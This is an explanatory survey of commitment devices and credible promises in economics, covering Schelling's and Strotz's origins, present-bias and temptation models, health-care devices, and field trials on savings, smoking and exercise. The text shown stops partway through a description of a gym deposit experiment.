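# Commitment devices and credible promises, from behavioural economics to artificial agents

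## What a commitment device is, and when a promise is credible

A commitment device is an arrangement that a person makes in advance to remove some of their later options, or to make those options less attractive, so that they will carry out a plan or keep a promise. People use these devices when they doubt that they will stick to a plan, or when they need someone else to believe a promise or a threat.

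*Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2012) reports an experiment on self-control at a Fortune 500 company's gym. According to the American Economic Association's *When do financial incentives lead to healthy habits?* (2016), the researchers first paid some employees $10 a visit for four weeks, then invited part of that group to deposit as much of their own money as they chose. Employees got the deposit back if they visited at least once every two weeks for the next two months. Otherwise, it went to charity. The deposit earned nothing, so an employee who always did as she planned had no reason to sign. The offer makes sense for someone who expects to find something better to do when it is time to exercise, because after 13 days away she must go the next day or lose the money.

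A borrower's promise to repay raises a different problem. Even if the borrower has plenty of willpower, the lender needs a reason to think that repaying will still suit the borrower once the money has changed hands. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noted that textbooks list both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that could not be sued would struggle to borrow because it could not bind itself to repay, so the right to be sued is useful even though it looks like a liability once a dispute has begun.

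### Two origins in the 1950s

Economists arrived at the idea twice, independently, at almost the same time. Schelling came to it through bargaining. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can announce that he will go no higher, but the seller knows he would rather pay more than lose the house, and so has no reason to believe him. Suppose the buyer now makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse, and Schelling concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

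He also saw how the bet could fail. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The bet then only shifts the bargaining from the buyer to the third party. A buyer who had made the same bet with many people would be safer, since the seller would have to find them all.

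In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later recollection, Schelling wrote that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself. He kept seeing it in practice during five years of work on the Marshall Plan and in foreign-aid and military negotiations, then wrote it up at Yale. The essay became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits with a decisive influence on game theory. Most game theorists of the 1950s worked with models that recorded only how much each group of players could secure by acting together. These models left out who moves first and who knows what, and assumed that players could bind themselves to any agreement. Reinhard Selten, who with John Harsanyi later rebuilt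 the theory around individual choices, remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised the question of how people commit themselves to promises and threats, which the prevailing approach had assumed away.

The other origin is the theory of saving. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) argued that a person who chooses the best plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth, and is free to reconsider later, will generally not follow it, even if nothing unexpected happens. This happens when the weight he gives a future pleasure depends on how far off it is. Strotz's example was drinking champagne next September 26. If the person values it because that day is his birthday, its weight stays the same as the date approaches. But if he discounts it because it is months away, its weight will probably rise as the day draws near, and a plan that balanced it against other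 pleasures may no longer seem best.

Discounting by distance causes no conflict only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion for every additional year of delay, so that a pleasure *t* years away gets a weight of kᵗ for some constant k. Somebody who discounts this way in 1956 compares 1957 with 1958 exactly as they will when 1957 arrives, so they keep to their earlier plan. Strotz could find no reason why people should naturally discount this way.

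He argued that a person who foresees the conflict can respond in two ways. They can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their future self, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. His examples of precommitment included joining the army and Christmas Clubs, savings schemes that people joined despite the low interest. He himself took his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often, and he explained it by uncertainty. A person who does not know what they will want, or what opportunities they will have, has a reason to pay to keep options open as well as to close them.

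Others had noticed the behaviour before Strotz. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* mentions Alfred Marshall's observation that the poor bought coal and alcohol in small amounts instead of keeping a cheaper stock at home. Strotz added an explanation, in which a person's valuations shift simply because time passes.

### How wide the definition should be

Half a century later, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, reviewed the research that had grown out of Strotz's side of the subject. They had expected to define a commitment device in one line and found that they could not. On their definition it is an arrangement by which a person restricts their own future choices, by making some of them more expensive and perhaps infinitely so, provided that it meets two further conditions:

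- its main aim is to help the person carry out plans for their own behaviour, where the risk of failure lies in that person and not in changing prices or in other people;
- it has no strategic purpose towards others.

Because of the requirement about aims, whether an arrangement counts as a commitment device depends on why the person entered it. A shopper may buy in bulk to save trips to the shop or to tie herself to a plan. A loan provides cash today and also forces regular payments, much as a savings plan would, so a borrower may take it for either reason. An economist who sees only the terms of the arrangement cannot tell which motive the person had.

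The definition excludes commitments made for strategic purposes, which are a large class. Bryan and colleagues give the example of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which commits Russia to destroy everything in response to a nuclear attack. Its builders want to deter the attacker, not to destroy everything. A woman who commits herself to an evening at the opera to keep her husband from a football game also falls outside the definition, although one who buys a season ticket to become more cultured may fall within it. Bryan and colleagues left out strategic cases to keep their review to one subject, but they say that devices aimed at spouses, relatives and neighbours matter, especially in developing countries.

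Game theorists focus on these excluded cases. The broad definition covers both Schelling's examples and Strotz's. It makes sense to group them, because in each case somebody acts early to change the options or payoffs that a decision-maker will face later. They differ in whom the device has to influence. A gym deposit needs to influence only the person who made it, while the house buyer's bet fails unless the seller also knows about it and believes it.

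Devices also differ in what backs them, and Bryan and colleagues place them on a spectrum from hard to soft. A hard commitment removes an option or carries a material penalty, such as losing interest for missing a monthly instalment. A soft commitment relies mainly on psychological consequences. For example, a saver who raids a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" loses no money but may lose some peace of mind. The gym scheme is a deposit contract, a common type of hard commitment that Rogers, Milkman and Volpp (2014), in *Commitment Devices*, describe as one in which people get their money back only if they reach a goal.

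### Ann, Ben and the loan

A small invented example shows what a promise needs to be credible. Ann has 10, which Ben could turn into 30 if she lent it to him. Ben promises to pay back 15. Ann decides whether to lend, and if she does, Ben then decides whether to pay her back.

| What happens | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ann does not lend | 0 | 0 |
| Ann lends and Ben keeps his promise | 5 | 15 |
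| Ann lends and Ben breaks his promise | −10 | 30 |

For now, we assume that each person cares only about their own money, they will never deal with each other again, no court will enforce the promise, and both know all this. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They begin at the last decision, work out what the person who makes it would choose, and treat that choice as settled. Then they do the same for the decision before it, and so on back to the first.

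Ben decides last. Once he has the money, he can keep his promise and gain 15 or break it and gain 30, so he breaks it. Ann can work this out before she lends. She would lose 10 by lending and nothing by refusing, so she does not lend. Both end with 0, although the loan would have created a total gain of 20.

The result is especially bad for Ben. If he were unable to keep the whole 30, and Ann knew it, she would lend, because she would gain 5, and Ben would gain 15. His freedom to cheat therefore costs him 15, and he never gets to use it. Saying "I will repay" doesn't help, even if he means it, because saying it costs him nothing and leaves him with the same choice later. A promise is credible when the promisee (here Ann) has reason to believe that, when the time comes, the promisor (Ben) will want to keep it or will be unable to break it.

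Schelling described a more symmetrical version of the problem, in which two players each gain by cheating on an agreement that both prefer to no agreement. If they must choose at the same time, both need a way to make enforceable promises. If one can wait for the other to act, only the player who moves last needs to make a binding promise. Ann needs no commitment device because she finishes her part before Ben begins his.

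The same method applies to self-control if we treat a person's earlier and later selves as separate players. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner, Rachel, who is about to start a ten-mile training run and expects that she will prefer to walk once she is on the way. She signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Her later self, already on the road, decides last. She runs if the value she then puts on running, plus the $1,000 she would save, outweighs the effort. If her earlier self predicted this correctly, she runs and pays nothing, but if she underestimated how unpleasant mile seven would be, she walks and loses the money.

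Ann refused to lend because she was certain Ben would cheat. In practice lenders are often unsure, because some borrowers keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. Suppose Ann thinks Ben will repay with probability p. A loan then brings her 5p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 15p − 10, so she gains only if p is greater than two thirds. She loses 1 on average if p is 60 per cent and gains 0.5 if it is 70 per cent.

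An honest Ben loses from this calculation too. If Ann thinks that six borrowers in ten would repay but cannot tell which, she turns all ten away, and each of the honest six loses the chance to gain 15. A commitment device is at least as useful to them as to the cheats. It only has to raise Ann's estimate of the chance of repayment above two thirds, not make repayment certain.

Ben might try to persuade Ann by promising to repay 20 instead of 15. She would then stand to gain 10 or lose 10, so a 50% chance of repayment would be enough for her to break even. But Ben would also save more by cheating, so offering the lender better terms makes his promise harder to believe.

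### What to ask of a device

How much a commitment device can do depends on what the promisor loses by breaking the promise, who checks that it is kept, who can release the promisor from it, and who knows about the arrangement.

A promise is credible only if, at the moment of temptation, the promisor would lose more by breaking it than he would gain. Ben would have to lose more than 15, whether in a bond lodged in advance or in the reputation he needs with other lenders. Schelling's counterexample is a contractor who has no assets to pay damages, in a country that does not imprison debtors. The prospect of a court ruling against him does not make his promise more credible.

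Attendance was easy to check at the company gym because members logged in by computer, but many promises are harder to verify. A voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so the buyer may have to pay him only if the buyer's candidate wins, which depends on many other voters. Schelling observed that such bargains end up tied to something visible, even when the parties care about something else. For example, employers pay salesmen a commission on sales because they cannot measure effort.

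The other party can safely hold the power to release someone from a promise, but not from a bargaining commitment. The house buyer must make sure that the seller can neither release him nor pay to have him released. Ben can leave that power with Ann, because once she has made the loan she has no wish to use it. Self-control is more awkward because the same person makes the promise and benefits from it, and on the thirteenth day she would gladly release herself. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus tells his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

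A gym deposit works even if it is kept secret, but a commitment in bargaining has to be visible to the other side. Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see and understand a needless surrender of flexibility. His extreme example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggested that the prisoner might confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he had nothing to confess, do something of the kind in front of his captor. The captor could then reveal the secret if the prisoner talked, but he would also keep that hold over him long after the kidnapping was over.

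## Binding one's future self

In ordinary consumer theory, nobody gains by having fewer options, because a person can ignore the ones she doesn't want. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) pointed out in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* that savers often behave as though this were false. Their examples were payroll savings plans, whole life insurance, piggy banks and the Christmas clubs Strotz discussed, which for many years paid no interest. Someone who gives up interest so that a bank will keep her money from her must expect that she will later want to spend it in a way she already disapproves of.

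Economists have several models of that expectation. All imply some demand for commitment devices, but they differ on how large a penalty a person needs and on whether a device can help someone who would have behaved well without it.

### Present bias

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a person choosing on 1 February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that when 1 April arrives, most people would put the work off and accept the extra hour. This is present bias, the tendency to give the earlier of two future dates more weight as it gets closer.

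The usual model of it, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, adds one number to the standard theory. Phelps and Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single person in conflict with her own later selves. At any moment she values what lies ahead as

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

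where u₀ is her pleasure or discomfort now, u₁ is the same thing one period from now, and so on. The number δ stands for ordinary impatience, which shrinks a pleasure by the same proportion for each further period of delay. The number β is an extra discount on everything that is not happening now. If β is 1, the extra discount disappears and she keeps to her plans. Laibson drew the case where β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99. The weight drops from 1 today to 0.594 one period ahead, and then only to 0.588 for the period after that.

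In an invented example, Nina is thinking on Monday about exercising on Tuesday. The effort will lower her utility by 6 on Tuesday, and the benefit will raise it by 10 on Wednesday. Her β is 0.5 and she has no other discounting, so δ is 1. On Monday both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so she halves both and values the session at 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. On Tuesday she halves only the benefit, so she values the session at (0.5 × 10) − 6 = −1 and stays at home, although nothing unexpected has happened.

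She will go on Tuesday only if staying at home brings an immediate penalty of at least 1 (assuming that she goes when the two options are equal). A penalty that falls on Wednesday has to be at least 2, because on Tuesday she halves that too. A charge on next month's bill therefore gives her less reason to go than having to pay the same sum in cash on the day.

With an immediate penalty of 1 for skipping, Nina goes to the session and never pays it. On Monday she would give up as much as 2 immediately to have the penalty in place, which shows why a person might pay to lose an option. A friend whose β is 1 would pay nothing for it, because he values the session at 4 on both days and would go without the penalty.

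Much of the evidence that people discount like Nina comes from choices between sums of money. Bryan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Thaler told students at the University of Oregon that they had won a prize, which they could take now or later. The median student thought $15 today was as good as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. So the prize had to double over the first three months, but grow by only two thirds over the last two years. In the Philippines, researchers asked clients of a microfinance lender to choose between 200 pesos now and 250 pesos in a month, and then between the same sums six and seven months away. These questions were hypothetical. Over a range of amounts, 28% of clients were more patient about the distant pair than the immediate one. A study of microfinance clients in India used real money and found such reversals in 20%.

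These answers fit present bias but don't establish it. Rubinstein argued that people may first look for similarities between the two offers. Six and seven months seem much alike, so people decide by the amount of money, whereas now and next month do not seem alike. And in both surveys, most clients did not reverse their choices in this way.

### Foreseeing the problem, or half foreseeing it

Nina will want a device only if she knows about her present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare sophisticated people, who foresee exactly how they will choose later, with naive people, who believe that their later selves will share today's preferences. Only a sophisticated person would want to limit her own choices, so O'Donoghue and Rabin take alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs as evidence that some people are sophisticated. They also note that people keep smoking or overeating while predicting that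 they will have the willpower to stop tomorrow, so most of us are probably a mixture.

In later work they described that mixture with a third number, the value that a person believes her β will have. A partially naive person knows that she is present-biased but underestimates the bias. Suppose Nina believes on Monday that her β on Tuesday will be 0.55, but it will be 0.5. She forecasts that the session will then be worth (0.55 × 10) − 6 = −0.5, so she arranges a penalty of 0.5 for missing it. On Tuesday the session is worth −1. She loses less by paying the penalty, so she stays at home.

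| β Nina expects on Tuesday | Her forecast of what going will be worth | Penalty she picks | What she does | Result, valued on Monday |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | −1 | 1 | Goes | 2 |
| 0.55 (partially naive) | −0.5 | 0.5 | Stays at home and pays | −0.25 |
| 1 (naive) | 4 | None | Stays at home | 0 |

The partially naive Nina ends up worse off than the naive one, who never signs anything. This happens only if she expects a β between 0.5 and 0.6, because at 0.6 or more she would think a device unnecessary. Within that range, the more accurate her expectation is, the more she loses. If she expects 0.51, she picks a penalty of 0.9, which still isn't enough, and loses nearly twice as much as before.

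This depends on her picking the smallest penalty she thinks will work. If she were certain of going, a penalty of 5 would leave her no worse off than one of 0.5. But people have reasons to keep the stakes low, since illness or a late train can also make them miss a session.

It also depends on her being certain of a wrong forecast. Eliaz and Spiegler proposed a different kind of naivety, which Bryan and colleagues discuss alongside this one. In their model, a person gives some probability to keeping her current preferences and the rest to having the preferences she really will have. If Nina thinks there is a nine in ten chance that her β will be 0.5 on Tuesday, she has good reason to choose a penalty of 1, and it works. A little of this kind of naivety does little harm, while a little of O'Donoghue and Rabin's kind can cause a sudden loss. Heidhues and Kőszegi found the same contrast in a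 model of credit-card borrowing, where the two assumptions lead to different conclusions about regulation. A company can also profit by selling partially naive customers a commitment too weak to bind them.

Sophistication can do harm when no commitment device is available. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that it helps with jobs that are unpleasant now and bring benefits later, because a sophisticated person knows that if she waits today she may well wait again tomorrow. But it can hurt her when a treat would be better later. She foresees that she will give in near the end, so she sees no point in holding out until then and gives in a little earlier. She foresees that too, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier point, until she takes the treat far too soon. A naive person, who wrongly expects to hold out, may do better by waiting. In such cases even a slight present bias can severely harm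 a sophisticated person, which gives her a strong reason to look for a device.

### Money that is hard to reach

Laibson was chiefly interested in saving. In his model a consumer can put money into an asset that takes one period to sell or borrow against, so she cannot spend it on impulse. He compared such assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, which was valuable only to an owner who left it alone. Pensions, houses and certificates of deposit work this way to some degree. By his count, illiquid assets made up over two thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994. That figure is a poor measure of how much people want to bind themselves, because they also buy houses to live in and pensions for the tax relief. He suggested that easier borrowing might have lowered American saving by removing commitments that people had relied on without thinking of them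 as commitments.

Laibson's model leaves out contracts that fine a present-biased consumer for not saving, although they might seem a simpler solution. He reasoned that her later self would want to renegotiate, and that American courts generally enforce damages that reflect the other party's likely loss, but not penalties meant to deter a breach. An outsider who agrees to fine a consumer for overspending loses nothing when she overspends, so the fine would not reflect a loss. Bryan and colleagues' runner, Rachel, promised a friend $1,000 if she walked, and the promise would seem just as hard to enforce if she refused to pay. A deposit avoids part of the problem, because the other side already has the money.

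### Temptations that people resist

Nina gains from a penalty only if it changes what she does. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) presents a model in which she can gain even if her behaviour stays the same. In its example, a person prefers in the morning to eat a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger at noon. If both are on the menu, she may order the vegetarian dish and still have a worse lunch than at a vegetarian restaurant, because resisting the hamburger took effort.

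The model describes how people rank menus as well as meals. Each option has a commitment value u, which is what it would be worth if it were the only thing on the menu, and a temptation value v. The value of a menu is

(the highest u + v on the menu) − (the highest v on the menu)

and the person chooses the option with the highest u + v. When she takes something other than the most tempting option, the gap in v between the two is her cost of self-control.

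Suppose that Nina, judging in advance, values going to the gym at 4 and staying at home at 0, and that the pull of the sofa is 3 and the pull of the gym is 0. Adding these together, going scores 4 and staying scores 3, so she goes, but the evening is worth only 4 − 3 = 1 to her because she has to resist the sofa. If she couldn't stay at home, it would be worth 4. She would therefore pay for a device that removed the sofa, even though she was going to the gym anyway. If the sofa's pull were 5, she would stay at home and end with 0, as the present-biased Nina does without a device.

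In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a commitment device can help even people who already behave well, because it reduces the temptation they have to resist. A trial that counts only gym visits will therefore miss part of the benefit. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) apply the idea to a small compulsory pension that pays no interest. A present-biased worker who still saves something on top gains nothing from the pension, because she cuts her own saving to make up for the contribution and loses the interest. A worker in Gul and Pesendorfer's model also benefits from having less cash in hand to tempt her, so she may come out ahead if interest rates are low.

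The temptation model may also explain why people hold houses and bank accounts at the same time. In a simple market with liquid and illiquid assets, present-biased investors would hold only one kind, because a person with spare cash can undo the effect of locking up a little more wealth. In the temptation model, every dollar out of reach makes self-control a bit easier, so it makes sense to hold both. The fact that people hold both favours the temptation model only if they hold illiquid assets partly for commitment.

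Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that their model has limits. They assume that only the most tempting option matters, so a trolley of ten desserts is no harder to resist than the most tempting one alone. In 2002 they knew of no experimental evidence on self-control in their sense. An experimenter would have to find people who pay to remove an option but don't take it when it is available.

### A planner and her doers

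Shefrin and Thaler start from the idea that self-control requires both a controller and someone to control. They divide a person into a planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer decides how much to consume in her own period and cares about nothing else. The planner consumes nothing and cares about how all the doers fare over a lifetime. In Strotz's model, by contrast, each self cares somewhat about later ones, but nobody is in overall charge. Thaler and Shefrin (1981) later published the theory under the same title, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed it in the scientific background to Thaler's Nobel prize in economics.

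A completely selfish doer needs a stronger device than a present-biased person does. On Tuesday, Nina's doer would feel the effort of 6 and care nothing for Wednesday's benefit or any penalty due then, so only an immediate penalty of 6 or more would make her act. The planner can also use willpower to influence the doer's preferences directly, but this takes mental effort. She will therefore want a device when it is less burdensome than willpower. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the head of an organisation whose staff have their own interests, and argue that people use many of the same techniques on themselves that organisations use on their staff.

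Dividing the person in this way also suggests different commitment devices. Bryan and colleagues mention a related model by Bernheim and Rangel, in which cues in the surroundings can put the short-run self in control. Someone who overspends at the mall might then do better to commit to staying away from it than to lock up her savings, because she avoids the cue and can still reach her money if her income falls.

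In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, Bénabou and Pycia showed that the preferences in Gul and Pesendorfer's model of a single tempted person can also describe a costly struggle between a planner and a doer. An economist therefore cannot tell from a person's choices among menus whether that person is a single self resisting temptation or two selves in conflict.

### Devices in health care

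In *Commitment Devices*, a short article for a medical journal, Rogers, Milkman and Volpp discuss how doctors and employers can get people to use devices that might help them. They cite a survey in which 81% of large American employers offered incentives for healthier behaviour, and present commitment devices as a separate approach, in which people impose the restriction or penalty on themselves.

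On their account, a commitment device has two basic features. People choose to use it, which requires them to notice the gap between their goals and their likely behaviour, and it attaches consequences to failure. Those consequences range from immutable, which later choices cannot reverse, to mutable, which people can soften. A person who takes disulfiram in the morning will be ill if she drinks that evening, even if she has changed her mind about the plan, whereas someone who buys small plates to eat less can fill one twice. The article lists nine examples, and the last column of the table below follows its discussion of consequences.

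| Device | How it works | Health goal | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit contract | The person loses money if she misses a goal by a set date | Any | Immutable |
| Temptation bundling | She allows herself a treat, such as television, only while doing something like exercise | Any | Mutable |
| Vices in small packages | Small packs limit portions of cigarettes, junk food or alcohol | Consume less | Mutable |
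| Small plates | They limit portions of food | Consume less | Mutable |
| Groceries ordered online | She avoids buying unhealthy food on impulse | Better diet | Mutable |
| Disulfiram | The drug makes her ill if she drinks alcohol | Treat alcoholism | Immutable |
| Treatment centre | She has no access to alcohol or drugs until professionals think she is ready | Treat addiction | Immutable |
| Annual gym membership | She pays nothing at each visit | More exercise | Mutable |
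| Exercise partner | She disappoints a friend if she doesn't turn up | More exercise | Not classified |

Bryan and colleagues' similar spectrum from hard to soft commitments describes the consequences of failure, while this one, from mutable to immutable, describes whether the person can still avoid those consequences when the time comes. A deposit contract with an independent judge is both hard and immutable. The exercise partner is soft, since no money changes hands, but immutable, since Nina can't undo at noon having left a friend waiting at seven. Small packs of cigarettes impose a material penalty, another trip to the shop, but a determined smoker can avoid it by buying three packs at once. Even disulfiram binds for a limited time, because the patient has to decide again whether to take it.

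Economic theory explains hard devices much better than soft ones. In the present-bias model, a label on a savings account should have no effect, because it takes nothing away from the saver. Bryan and colleagues discuss one possible explanation of how a label could work, but do not find it convincing. Over a long enough horizon, the game between a person's successive selves has many possible outcomes, and a label might help them settle on a good one. This leaves open why the later selves would not treat the label as cheap talk (a message that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody). Bryan and colleagues regard this gap in the theory as serious, since soft commitments seem to be more common than hard ones.

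Rogers, Milkman and Volpp think that health care makes too little use of devices of either kind. A trial among smokers had reported good results, but in some studies only a few per cent of people accepted the offer of a device. They suspect the main reason is that people don't notice the gap between their own intentions and actions, and they propose that health professionals point it out to patients. They would also enrol patients automatically and let them opt out, as employers do with retirement savings plans, and remove needless complexity. Patients who have failed once and suffered the consequences need encouragement to try again.

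Their other proposals concern devices that people have already accepted. They want researchers to test whether devices can help people maintain a change, such as weight loss, as well as start one. They suggest first goals that are challenging but achievable, well-timed reminders, and quick positive feedback, which wireless technology makes cheaper. They also propose non-financial penalties, such as telling relatives when a patient stops taking her medicine. *Commitment Devices to Improve Unhealthy Behaviors* (Rogers, Milkman and Volpp, 2014), a reply published later that year, again argued for wider use of the devices in health care.

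Nina's example suggests some caution with these remedies. If a doctor tells a naive Nina about present bias and she then expects a β of 0.55, she moves from the bottom row of her table to the middle one. She now signs up, fails and pays the penalty, whereas before she only stayed at home. The doctor would therefore have to help her choose the size of the penalty too. Opt-out enrolment has a different weakness, because a patient who never got round to opting out has not chosen a device in the sense the article's definition requires. That matters a good deal when the device is a deposit, though hardly at all when it is a smaller plate.

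### Which self should decide

A commitment device enforces an earlier judgement against a later one, and the earlier judgement may be mistaken. Bryan and colleagues illustrate this with Rachel's run. Her contract can work as she intended and still leave her worse off if the run was not worth the effort. While running, she probably knows more about how hard it is than she did at home, where she may have forgotten how much the last run hurt.

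Shefrin and Thaler had noticed the same gap in Strotz's argument. They imagine a man who prefers fish for dinner when he shops at three in the afternoon but will prefer meat by dinner time. Knowing this gives him no reason to buy fish, unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. But a diner who knows he always makes the mistake of ordering too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen would be sensible to phone in his order at three. Strotz trusted plans for the distant future more than choices about immediate pleasures, but Shefrin and Thaler thought this was his own value judgement and did not follow from his model.

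O'Donoghue and Rabin side with the planner in most situations. They ask what a fully informed person would want now for her future behaviour, which means removing β from the calculation. Nina's session is then worth 4, and her reluctance on Tuesday counts as an error. They know this standard is disputable and rely mainly on a weaker one, under which an outcome is better only if the person prefers it at every point in time. The weaker standard doesn't settle Nina's case, because one of her selves always objects. With the penalty in place, Tuesday's Nina does something worth −1 to her, whereas staying at home without the penalty would have been worth 0.

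Gul and Pesendorfer deny that either choice is a mistake. In their model, Nina's preferences never change. She wants to avoid temptation on Monday, she still bears the strain of it on Tuesday, and removing an option that she didn't want in advance leaves her plainly better off. They object that the long-run standard separates what is good for people from what they choose. An economist who uses it may conclude that smokers would gain from a higher cigarette tax even if smokers vote against one. Gul and Pesendorfer would treat such a vote as evidence against any model that implies smokers should want the tax.

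Bryan and colleagues take no side, though they lean towards considering psychological evidence as well as people's choices. That seems right for Rachel, because signing the contract and later wanting to walk could equally mean that her will was weak at mile seven or that her judgement was poor when she signed. Asking her the next morning would be of limited help, because by then she has the benefit of the run and her memory of the pain has begun to fade.

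## Field experiments on savings, smoking and exercise

People who sign commitment contracts are probably keener to change than people who refuse them, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the contracts' effect. In field trials, researchers instead offer contracts to people chosen at random, then compare everyone who received an offer, including those who refused it, with everyone who did not. This measures the effect of making the offer, which is usually much smaller than the effect on those who accept, because most people refuse.

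### A savings account with a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account at the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Each customer chose a target date or amount and could not withdraw her money until she reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so customers who trusted themselves to leave their savings alone gained nothing by choosing it.

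The trial covered 1,777 existing or former customers. Ashraf and her colleagues assigned 842 of them to the locked account and left 469 alone as a control group. The other 466 received a marketing visit, because bank staff sold the locked account door to door, and being asked about savings goals might lead people to save more even without a lock. Staff used the same script in both groups up to the mention of the new account, but encouraged the marketing group to save in their existing accounts instead.

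Of the 710 customers who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average bank savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the locked account than in the control group. Customers had started with about 500 pesos, so this was a gain of roughly 80%. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, they saved an average of about 1,700 pesos more.

Savings vary a lot between customers, so these averages are imprecise. The gain over the control group is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual standards, and the gain over the marketing group (288 pesos) is not significant. The evidence is firmer on how many people saved more. Customers assigned to the locked account were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group, and 6 points more likely than the marketing group, to raise their savings by more than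 20%.

The lock prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits, and about half of the accounts never received a second one. Customers who chose a target sum had a reason to keep saving, since they couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it, but only six of the 62 had done so after a year. Automatic transfers would have kept the deposits coming, but only two of the 202 customers wanted them, and many said they didn't use their ordinary accounts regularly enough. By the end of the year, 110 accounts with a target date had come due, and customers left the money in 109 of them. They may have valued the lock, though many of the accounts held so little that their owners may not have bothered to withdraw it.

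The offer helped customers who had rarely used the bank before but made no noticeable difference to already active savers, who were also less likely to accept it.

The lock may have helped some women keep money from their families as well as from themselves. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered their own account. Bryan and colleagues' definition of a commitment device excludes accounts opened to keep money from a husband. Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence that married women were more likely than single women to sign up, so keeping money from husbands was probably not the main reason for demand.

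### Smokers who stake their own money

Bryan and colleagues cite surveys in which about 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely, but also estimates that no more than 7% of attempts succeed in a given year.

In a trial published in 2010, Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account where they could deposit money for six months before taking a nicotine test. Those who failed the test lost the money. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports that 11% of smokers accepted the offer, and that the group offered the account was 3 percentage points more likely to quit. Among those who signed up, 66% failed the test and lost 277 pesos on average.

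This effect is large among the smokers who sign up but small among all those who receive the offer. Of 1,000 smokers who receive it, about 110 sign up, and about 37 of those pass the test. The offer creates about 30 extra quitters and doesn't change whether the other 970 people smoke. If it affects only the people who sign, about seven of the 37 would have quit anyway, so signing raises a smoker's chance of quitting more than fivefold, from about 6% to 34%. The published figures are rounded, so the true multiple could be quite different.

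If 90 of the 1,000 smokers would have quit without any offer and 120 quit with it, the offer raises the quit rate from 9% to 12%. That is an increase of a third, or three extra quitters per hundred smokers. About 73 people also lose their deposits, more than two for each extra quitter.

Giné and colleagues gave people a surprise test after twelve months, six months after anyone had money at stake, and found that the difference between the groups remained.

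Halpern and colleagues compared deposits directly with rewards in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015). The 2,538 participants were employees of CVS Caremark, an American pharmacy company, and their relatives and friends. Some could earn up to $800 for giving up smoking for six months. Others had to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back with another $650 if they succeeded. A third group received the usual help, such as information and quitting aids.

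In one trial, 90% of smokers offered a reward for quitting accepted it, compared with 13.7% of those offered a programme that required a deposit. After six months, 15.7% of everyone offered a reward had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of those offered a deposit programme and 6.0% of those given the usual help. Rewards did better overall because many more people took part. But Halpern and colleagues estimated that, among the 13.7% who would accept either programme, the deposit produced a quit rate about 13 percentage points higher than the reward.

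People therefore seem to be motivated more by their own money than by the same sum from somebody else, but few will deposit it. The low take-up is striking because this deposit came with a possible profit of $650, so even a smoker with no self-control problem who expected to quit would have had good reason to accept.

### Gym contracts after a month of pay

The company gym trial combined the two approaches. Royer and colleagues divided 1,000 participants into three groups. The first received neither payments nor a contract, the second received four weeks of payments, and the third received the same payments and was then offered a deposit contract that required a visit every two weeks. The second group got almost the same email as the third. Their version encouraged them not to miss more than 14 days but did not mention staking money.

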